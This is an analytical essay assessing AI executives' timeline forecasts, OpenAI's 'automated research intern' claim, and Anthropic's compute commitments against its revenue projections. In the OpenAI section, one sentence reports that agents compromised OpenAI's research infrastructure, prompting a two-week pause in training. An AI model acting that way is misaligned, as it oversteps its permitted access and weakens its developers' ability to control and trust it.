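- It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments and giving people instructions.
- It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks on a task, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.

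Amodei's summary is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The definition is clearer than most, but Anthropic's statements leave it unclear how likely the forecast is. In a blog post about its recommendations, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to Amodei's essay. In the essay, Amodei says only that such AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In the document it submitted, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This wording is compatible with a probability of 20 percent, whereas "we expect" suggests one above 50 percent.

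Amodei gave a probability at the Council on Foreign Relations, but for a longer period. He said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in two, three or maybe four years. Someone who gives a 75 percent chance by March 2029 could easily give less than half that by March 2027. Greenblatt uses 50 percent for early 2027 as a working assumption.

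He also proposes a rule for resolving the prediction. AI that meets the definition should be able to do nearly all AI research and development without human help, nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company in most fields, and most office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction was false.

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent. His main reason was METR's trend in time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. If the trend continued, models at the end of 2026 would complete 16-hour tasks 50 percent of the time and 3-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. He roughly halved these task lengths because he thought models did worse on real work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. He also expected the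 last few percent of an engineer's job to be hard to automate. He estimated that engineers who worked ten times faster might make AI progress only 70 percent faster, because automating engineering wouldn't speed up everything else.

Anthropic had published no intermediate milestones, so Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen for powerful AI to exist by March 2027. The last row shows his own forecast.

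| Date | Speedup of research engineers | Tasks AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (starting point) | 1.3× | 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8× | one day |
| June 2026 | almost 3× | two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5× | many months |
| December 2026 | AI does nearly all research engineering | |
| Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026 | 1.75× | nearly one day |

Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt forecast. By the middle of the year, METR had found a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. Greenblatt's trend line didn't reach 16 hours until December. His halving reduces METR's result to at least one working day, which he also forecast for December. METR's July factor of 2.3 to 2.7 for researchers is higher than his figure for the end of the year, though the two don't measure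 quite the same thing.

It is harder to say whether progress was fast enough for Anthropic's date. July's factor of 2.3 to 2.7 is somewhat below the "almost 3" that the timeline needed in June, and METR gave reasons to think the true value was lower. In September Anthropic published a more direct measure, saying that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). In Greenblatt's timeline, AI does virtually all of this work by February 2027, five months later. Claude's share of merged code rose from about 50 to over 80 percent in seven months, so a jump of that size has some precedent, but leading research is harder than writing code for it.

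Anthropic still sounds confident. In November it said it was close to a threshold of drastically faster progress, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). As of early December 2026 the prediction is open, and under Greenblatt's rule it has until the middle of 2027. If Anthropic meant a probability of about 50 percent, a miss alone would be only mild evidence against its judgment. Greenblatt cares more about whether the company would admit a miss, and after the exchange with Benioff he worried that it would do so late or not at all.

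At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that models might be six to 12 months away from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from start to finish. This prediction improves on the 90 percent one by covering the whole job rather than just writing code, but "might", "most" and "maybe all" make it hard to test. The window runs from July 2026 to January 2027. In May 2026, by Anthropic's count, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it in Claude Code, up 50 percentage points in six months. (Another copy of Claude judged the success.) People were still choosing the goals and reviewing much of the code, so whether the prediction counts as correct depends on how much of the job one considers that work to be.

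### Musk's moving date

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, Tesla and SpaceX, was less ambiguous in April 2024, when he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. Fortune (2024) reported the remark along with some of his earlier dates. Musk had said for years that self-driving Teslas were imminent, SpaceX had originally planned to fly to Mars by 2024, and Tesla's Cybertruck had come out more than two years late.

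The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus immediately disputed Musk's prediction in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. He offered to bet a million dollars against it, and an investor offered to raise the stake to ten million, but Musk didn't respond. At the end of 2025, jessicata graded the prediction "Mostly false", but noted that it is hard to evaluate because AI's abilities are so uneven. Musk had already named another date earlier that year, saying that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come in 2025, and if not, "next year for sure".

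On 31 August 2026, Musk wrote on X that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared this with the 2024 statement and concluded that Musk had quietly moved the date back by two years. The statements were nearly 29 months apart, so by Musk's own dates, the event had come less than five months closer.

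The newer statement leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet than the older one. But *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reports that three weeks later Musk was again talking about all fields, by the end of 2027 or 2028 at the latest.

Forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something new, and someone whose median is always 18 months away could in principle be reacting honestly to each disappointment. But having to move a date back more than once is evidence that the forecaster's method gives dates that are too early. Musk doesn't seem to have taken this into account, since his new dates are about as near as the old ones were when he gave them, and he has called at least one of the new dates certain.

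### The argument from motive

Marcus thinks the explanation is simple. Musk's projections are wrong in the direction that raises his companies' stock prices, and journalists let him get away with it. Many people apply the same reasoning to AI leaders in general. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Leaders of AI companies gain if people believe that extremely capable AI is near, because it attracts investors, customers and staff.
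2. People who gain from a claim tend to make it whether or not the evidence supports it.
3. If someone would make a claim either way, hearing it tells you little about the evidence.
4. So the dates that leaders give are little evidence of when such AI will arrive.

The third step is ordinary probability. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance of AGI by a certain date, and a company leader then predicts it. If the leader would make that prediction 90 percent of the time when AGI really will arrive by then and 10 percent of the time when it won't, your estimate should rise to 50 percent. If the second figure is 60 percent instead, your estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. It shouldn't fall in either case, so even if the argument works, it gives you a reason to ignore a leader's date but no reason to believe in a later one.

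The first step is mostly true, but early dates also alarm the public and invite regulation, and a missed date can damage trust. Greenblatt points out that Anthropic has reasons to exaggerate progress, but that its plan for reducing the risks of AI depends partly on people believing what it says about its models. How much a missed date hurts a forecaster depends on whether anybody keeps track of the predictions, and Musk's missed dates have hurt him very little.

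The second step is the weakest. Leaders with similar motives give different dates, so motive alone can't determine them. In 2025, for example, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was probably three to five years away, while Musk was saying one or two. The same leader can also change his mind. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in an interview published in September 2026 that he now thought the field might be on a short path to superintelligence, which he had not thought a year earlier. He had a company to finance in both years, so something other than motive must have changed.

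People without a company to promote make the same mistake. jessicata found that most of the graded predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress, and many came from independent programmers and commentators. One forecaster was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year. As jessicata says, there is a selection effect, because people who expect dramatic things soon are more likely to announce it. The same effect probably applies to chief executives. Someone who thinks AGI is 40 years away is unlikely to found a company to build it, so the leaders of such companies will tend to predict early dates even if they are all sincere.

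### What leaders know and what they spend

A common and correct reply to the argument is that leaders see models before anyone else does, which should help them forecast a few months ahead. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview before the public had access to it. But Amodei's 90 percent prediction looked only a few months ahead and, on the most favorable reading, was about his own company, and he still missed by about a year. In October 2025 he also overstated the current figure at Anthropic, which he could have looked up.

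Another reply is that leaders back their dates with money, but Anthropic's spending shows only that it expects a great deal of demand, not that it expects a "country of geniuses" by a particular date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion and interprets the filing to mean that its central plan is AI that improves itself. Companies don't sign contracts that large just for publicity. But a purchase can make sense at a fairly low probability of success, as with the $10 billion data center, and compute is worth having even if AI only becomes good enough to sell a lot of software.

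The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more compute if AGI was imminent. A company certain of its date would buy as much as it could, so one that buys less is allowing for the date to be wrong by a year or two. That is sensible, and outsiders should allow for it too.

In the same interview, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". This is the best of the three replies, because AI now writes over 90 percent of Anthropic's code, and people who dismissed the prediction as absurd were more wrong than he was. But an error of a year or two makes the forecast much less useful to a company choosing how much hardware to order. Anyone whose prediction eventually comes true could also say that only the timing was off. If AI surpasses every human in 2031, Musk could say this about his prediction of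 2025.

One late prediction isn't enough to show how to correct Anthropic's date for powerful AI, early 2027. Amodei's code prediction came true about a year later than he said, and adding a year to the date for powerful AI gives early 2028. But the code prediction also took at least three times as long to come true as he said, and multiplying the two years from March 2025 to early 2027 by three gives early 2031.

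### Overconfidence without a motive

Executives also give bad forecasts when they have nothing to gain. *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, shows this using ten years of quarterly surveys of chief financial officers, mostly at American companies. The executives forecast the return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, over the following year. Each gave a best guess, a low figure with a one-in-ten chance that the return would be lower, and a high figure with a one-in-ten chance that it would be higher, so the return should have landed between the low and high figures 80 percent of the time.

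In more than 13,300 forecasts by executives, the actual result fell within the range they gave only 36 percent of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve around the best guess, the ranges would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to be right as often as the executives expected. The executives lowered the low end of their ranges when markets were turbulent, but not by enough, and their ranges failed most often in those periods.

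Finance chiefs can't move the S&P 500 by answering a survey, so salesmanship doesn't explain the result. The executives were overconfident, which is different from being too optimistic, because the return could fall above or below their ranges. Amodei's "three to six months" is also a narrow range, and moving it a year later would not have widened it. The comparison is imperfect, because stock returns are very hard to predict and an AI company's leader knows far more about AI than a finance chief knows about next year's market. But the study found that executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects, and that their companies invested and borrowed more.

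## OpenAI's target of an automated research intern by September 2026

Amodei and Musk both missed the dates they forecast. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met one of its targets, to have an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI was building the system it had forecast, and it also set the criteria for success and judged whether it had met them.

### A goal that became a prediction

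On 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a livestream that the company aimed to have an automated, intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Altman described these targets as goals. He wrote afterward that "we may totally fail at this goal", but that the public should know about it because the effects could be so large, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. If they were only goals, a miss would be weak evidence about OpenAI's judgment. But The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expected.

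Altman later described the target as a prediction too. He told OpenAI's developer conference in September 2026 that the company had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the goal within 12 months (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). If a company sets goals and calls them predictions only once it has met them, its forecasting record will look better than it is.

### When OpenAI defined the intern

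OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the 6 September post announcing that the company had met its target, defines a research intern as an AI system that can do clearly specified research work "under human direction". The definition covers work that a skilled person would need several days to finish.

The descriptions from before the deadline are looser. The Decoder reported from the livestream that the intern would significantly speed up human research. *OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher* already mentions work that takes a person several days, so OpenAI didn't add that part at the end. OpenAI may have come to expect less independence from the intern, though. In March 2026, S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* described an "autonomous" intern that could handle specific research problems from start to finish, while the September description has it working "under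 human direction". S5 Labs was summarizing OpenAI's plans secondhand, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI lowered its target.

A bigger problem is that even the September definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction a person may give. It could be met both by an agent that finishes one three-day task in ten with someone correcting it every hour and by one that finishes nine in ten alone.

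It is therefore hard to say when the event happened, or whether OpenAI was first. METR gave Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days, so on a lenient reading Anthropic may have had a research intern before OpenAI announced one. However, METR's standard differs from OpenAI's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its task lengths are based on how long the work would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than an experienced OpenAI researcher.

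### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI supported its announcement with internal data on coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by writing and running code. "Researcher" in these data means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. OpenAI added up the agents' running time and counted every eight hours as a day, so one person with three agents running for a full workday would give a figure of 3. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this three days of research "output", but the figure measures only running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds a full day. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, the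 figure doesn't measure how many researchers the agents could replace.

The median researcher used more than $600 of compute a day on agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, not on its own costs. The number of experiments per person running them was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

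Researchers also posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours. I find this more convincing than the spending, because people usually stop asking colleagues for help only when they can get it elsewhere. But it shows that agents are good at troubleshooting, not that they can do research.

OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than these metrics suggest. (The writer Ramez Naam uses the data to argue against extrapolating trends.)

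The success rates are the measure closest to the definition of a research intern. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from researchers' real work, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may inflate the rates if those tasks failed more often. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

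Eight hours is one working day. The text of the announcement includes no success rate for tasks that take a few days, although these are the most demanding part of the definition.

### The jagged frontier

OpenAI published more data on 18 November in a second post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but with the subtitle "The jagged frontier". The phrase refers to how uneven AI's abilities are. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates at which agents finished tasks with no human help:

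| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

At the September conference, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said the models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without help, which is consistent with these figures.

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on their own at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. An average over such different tasks depends heavily on what researchers choose to delegate. If they gave agents equal numbers of both kinds, the success rate would be 52 percent. If they learned to delegate four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68 percent, even if the agents hadn't improved. The average could also fall, since researchers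 who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation may have affected its figures.

News reports of the November data only cover tasks of up to eight hours, so any success rate for a three-day task is a guess. Going from the shorter group of tasks to the longer one roughly doubles the task length and multiplies October's success rate by about 0.76. If the same pattern holds, two more doublings give a success rate of 20 percent at about three working days. If a three-day task is more like three consecutive one-day tasks that must all succeed, the rate is 4 percent. The definition allows human direction, which would raise both numbers. Without it, OpenAI's intern probably fails at most tasks of that length.

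OpenAI's staff have mixed opinions of the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The choice was hypothetical. People OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

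By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of computing a day, about four times as much as in August. EconoTimes lists a switch to more expensive models as one possible reason.

### Grading your own forecast

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged whether it had met the goal. These are separate problems, and some are more serious than others.

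The least serious of these problems is that OpenAI also did the work it was forecasting. It could move people and compute to the intern as the deadline approached, so meeting the target is evidence that OpenAI can plan its own projects, but only weak evidence that it can forecast things it doesn't control, such as customer demand. OpenAI didn't fully control the project either. In July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

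The loose definition is a more serious problem. Almost any realistic result could have counted as meeting the target, so OpenAI deserves little credit for the prediction. In March, its agents finished only 13 percent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, yet even they arguably met the wording of the September target.

OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the target, which matters because it stood to gain from announcing a success three weeks before a developer conference. In its favor, it also published figures that weaken the claim, including the high rate of human intervention.

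Anthropic had the opposite incentive in August 2026, when it reported on the risks of automated research. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two. It thought this more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR read the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

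So a company has reason to announce an achievement early and a danger sign late, even when both depend on the same ability. An outside reviewer with access to the data interpreted it differently.

### Outside predictions of an AI intern

People outside OpenAI had been forecasting something similar since 2024. On Manifold's *AI for AI 1*, a play-money prediction market whose prices imply probabilities, traders bet on when an AI will be able to do "intern-level" machine learning engineering. The market's creator listed abilities this would involve, such as turning a research paper into a rough working program, comparing two algorithms and avoiding beginner's mistakes like testing a model on its own training data. The AI would not have to invent new algorithms.

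Some time after February 2025, the traders put the chance at 75 percent by the start of 2026 and 78 percent by the start of 2027. The intern in their question is easier to build than OpenAI's, because nothing on the list has to take several days. The question's creator will also settle it "somewhat subjectively". Still, a good forecaster with no inside information could have expected some kind of AI intern by OpenAI's date, so meeting that date wouldn't show that OpenAI had special foresight.

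After OpenAI's announcement, the forecasting company FutureSearch considered a stricter milestone that requires an "autonomous" system. It gave a 43 percent chance that the milestone had been met, mainly because it was unclear whether the announcement qualified. The disagreement is over what "autonomous" means, so more data from OpenAI might not settle it.

### What an outside test would need

The Manifold question *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* has much better rules. It concerns OpenAI's internal benchmark of research and engineering problems. The AI may not cost more than paying a person to solve the same problems, and it can't submit many answers and let a grader pick the best. Eli Lifland, who doesn't work for OpenAI, makes the final decision. But OpenAI still runs the test, and if it publishes no results for 2026, the question has no answer. The traders'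 median forecast was a score of about 40 percent.

An outside judge therefore needs access to the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far such an assessment can currently go. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, without taking payment. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3.

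Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR had the right to disclose the redactions. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

A test of OpenAI's intern could use the same kind of access. Before anyone decides what to delegate, the judges would randomly draw a hundred tasks from researchers' plans, each expected to take a skilled person two to four days. Agents would attempt them with at most an hour of human help per task. Experts from outside the company would grade the results without knowing whether an agent or a person had done the work, and the agents would pass if they succeeded on at least half the tasks. All of these numbers are debatable, but any changes would have to be made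 before the results came in.

The tasks need to be that long. METR (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters which results would change their forecasts of AI progress. Both groups thought that an AI beating humans on the day-long tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark would barely change their forecasts, since many already expected it by 2027.

Even if the intern passed, that wouldn't show that it speeds up research, which was its purpose according to the livestream. To measure the speedup, OpenAI would have to randomly assign projects to teams with and without agents, and the survey suggests that researchers would hate to work without them.

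### What March 2028 requires

The next target, an automated researcher, is a much larger step. ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* reports that Pachocki described it on the livestream as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on" large research projects. In September 2026, OpenAI described it as a system that "can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.) The system would enable "iterative improvements", with each generation of AI helping to build the next.

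OpenAI says it is making "strong progress", but it also reports that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents wrote, according to the company. A researcher who runs whole projects has to do this work, though an intern does not.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. Full automation is probably a higher bar than OpenAI's, since it leaves no necessary work for people, but Redwood's date is also nine months later. The gap between the two forecasts depends on what OpenAI means by "supervision". Altman said in October 2025 that part of the goal was to "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.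 The September description includes no success rate or limit on how much people may supervise.

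## Buying computing power on a revenue forecast: Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI has much less control over its revenue than over its research intern, because customers decide how much they spend. Frontier AI companies still commit to buying compute a year or more ahead, while their customers commit to far less. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

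### Why Amodei wouldn't order for the trend

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports the arithmetic Amodei used to justify Anthropic's caution in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached roughly $10 billion a year. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion a year. Because data centers take one to two years to build, a company that trusted the trend would have to order enough computing power now for $1 trillion in annual revenue.

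If he bought that much compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The same would happen if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late. Because growth compounds, either error would leave a large shortfall. A company with $10 billion in revenue that plans for two years of tenfold growth expects to reach $1 trillion. It would reach only $250 billion if revenue grew fivefold a year, and $100 billion if the growth came a year late.

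Amodei was much surer of the technology than of the revenue. He thought a "country of geniuses" could arrive in one to two years, but that the trillions in revenue might take another one or two years, or conceivably five. A new drug, for example, still has to be tested, approved and manufactured. So a company could forecast its models' abilities correctly and still go bankrupt if the revenue came later than it expected.

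His example is extreme because it assumes that a company spends all its expected revenue on compute. Anthropic spent about half of its revenue on compute a few months later. He also pointed out that nobody could supply the largest orders people imagine. But smaller orders involve the same choice, and he preferred to risk turning customers away. He accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending without understanding the risk.

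### The newsvendor rule

Deciding how much to order before knowing demand is an old problem in operations research, called the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning, loses a sale for every copy too few, and throws away any left unsold. The best order size depends on Cu, the loss from being one unit short, and Co, the loss from having one unit unused.

Suppose the vendor has ordered Q units and is considering one more. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand is no higher than Q. The extra unit saves Cu if demand is higher than Q, and wastes Co if it isn't. It is worth ordering as long as

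(1 − F(Q)) × Cu > F(Q) × Co

The vendor should stop where the two sides are equal, which is where

F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

If Cu is 3 and Co is 1, the right side is 0.75, so the vendor should order up to the 75th percentile of demand, which demand has a 25 percent chance of exceeding. A vendor who does this will have papers left over on about three days out of four, so leftovers alone don't show that the forecast was bad.

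How much compute a company should order also depends on how uncertain its forecast is. Suppose two AI companies both have a median forecast of fivefold growth, but one puts the 75th percentile at sixfold and the other at eightfold. The second should order a third more compute.

### When a mistake can end the company

The rule assumes that the last idle unit costs no more than the first. That is reasonable for a vendor who places a small order every day, but not for a company whose order is several times its revenue.

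A hypothetical company has $10 billion in revenue and $15 billion in the bank. It needs 80 cents of compute for each dollar of revenue, including the compute for training its next model, and for simplicity it has no other costs. Its revenue could grow either fivefold or tenfold next year, and it has to order next year's compute now.

| Order | Demand grows 5x | Demand grows 10x |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion of compute | $10 billion profit | $10 billion profit, $50 billion of sales turned away |
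| $80 billion of compute | $30 billion loss | $20 billion profit |

Ordering too little costs the company only $10 billion in the first year, but the customers it turns away may stay with a competitor. Suppose losing them costs another $110 billion in future profits. A $40 billion shortage of compute then costs $120 billion in all, so Cu is 3. Having $40 billion of idle compute costs $40 billion, so Co is 1. Under the rule, the company should place the larger order unless the chance of fivefold growth is above 75 percent.

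But the company can't cover a $30 billion loss with $15 billion. If nobody rescues it, the owners lose everything, including the profits they would have made from existing customers. If the company would otherwise be worth $300 billion, the mistake costs them $300 billion instead of $40 billion. The larger order then makes sense only if the chance of fivefold growth is below about 29 percent. At even odds, the best order under the newsvendor rule is $80 billion of compute, but accounting for the risk of insolvency lowers it to $40 billion.

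With $40 billion in the bank, the same company would survive the mistake and could follow the rule. A large reserve therefore partly makes up for a poor forecast, but the company has to raise it in advance, because investors are least willing to help just after growth has disappointed them. The head of a company with little to lose might place the larger order despite the risk of failure, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, and suppliers and lenders bear the remaining losses.

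### Anthropic's projections were too low

Anthropic reports annualized revenue, which it calls "run-rate revenue". According to Anthropic (2025), this was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion that August. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that it would be nearly $10 billion by the end of the year, and that Anthropic had told investors it could reach $70 billion by 2028.

If "by 2028" means the end of that year, Anthropic needed to nearly double its revenue every year, which would have put it at about $19 billion at the end of 2026. Anthropic (2026) already put the figure above $47 billion in May, and Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* says it passed $65 billion in July. Anthropic had almost reached its 2028 figure in about seven months. It more recently projected revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Morningstar's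 *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

The tenfold trend that Amodei refused to rely on has been much closer so far. It implies about $100 billion at the end of 2026, as Reuters' sources also expected. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, which would have to grow by nearly half to reach $100 billion.

Anthropic did better one quarter ahead. For the second quarter of 2026 it projected $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The results were $11.6 billion and $974 million, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports. The revenue projection was only 6 percent too low in a quarter when revenue more than doubled. The profit projection was much further off, because profit is a small difference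 between two large numbers. (Anthropic may also have defined profit differently in the projection.)

Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter, from 144 percent in the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Contract discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models, saying that customers disliked several of them while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

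*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates revenue for the next four quarters under two assumptions about growth. Revenue will total $193.6 billion if it keeps growing at the third quarter's pace, and $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing.

### Commitments of $895 billion

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its planned stock market listing. The filing gave no total for the company's commitments, and journalists who added them up disagreed. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) put the total at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Kahn's article put it as high as $750 billion.

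Anthropic disclosed in its amended filing of 2 November that it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Months earlier, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* had reported that the company internally estimated its cloud costs through 2029 at $80 billion. Anthropic's revenue forecast turned out to be too low, so it had to expand its compute plan.

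The payments run for up to two decades. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that about $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The payments due over the next year would therefore equal 36 percent of revenue on the faster of Cape Fear Advisors' two paths and 85 percent on the slower one.

Much of this money is committed. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examined seven agreements worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of them by value. As of June, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic may also have to drop some customers, because it estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its usage policy. That is about $2 billion of the $33.2 billion in nine-month revenue reported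 in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026).

So far, though, customers have increased their spending. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September, which means that customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then.

Anthropic also may not have to pay the full total, because about $213.8 billion of it depends on unmet conditions or falls under contracts with a right to terminate. A supplier may first have to find financing, a building or a permit. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its site.

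These conditions protect Anthropic if demand for AI falls and lenders stop financing data centers, because some of the contracts will lapse when Anthropic no longer needs them. But if lenders pull back while Claude's customers keep buying more, Anthropic will be short of compute. Almost none of the conditional payments are due before October 2027, so the conditions do little to reduce next year's bill.

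Another option is a program called Anthropic Direct, in which Anthropic leases chips and places them in data centers that its partners run. It secures the buildings and power early and chooses the chips later, when it knows more about its needs. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data center's cost. If Anthropic can wait to order that equipment, it needs a forecast two or three years ahead only for the buildings and power, and can order the rest on a shorter forecast.

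Anthropic's best protection is its cash. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and its share sale in November raised $81 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Existing shareholders were also selling, so Anthropic may not have received all of that. If its revenue stopped growing now, its committed payments for the next year would slightly exceed its revenue, and it would have to cover staff and all other costs from savings, which it could do for a year. Amodei's warning that being off by a year means bankruptcy doesn't apply to Anthropic at the end of 2026, because it was about a much larger order by a company with much less money.

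### The price of ordering too little

Anthropic had not ordered enough long-term compute to meet demand in 2026, so it rented more at short notice. In the third quarter it received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than the same compute under its multi-year deals. The $5.0 billion equals about half of its compute bill for the quarter.

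| 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

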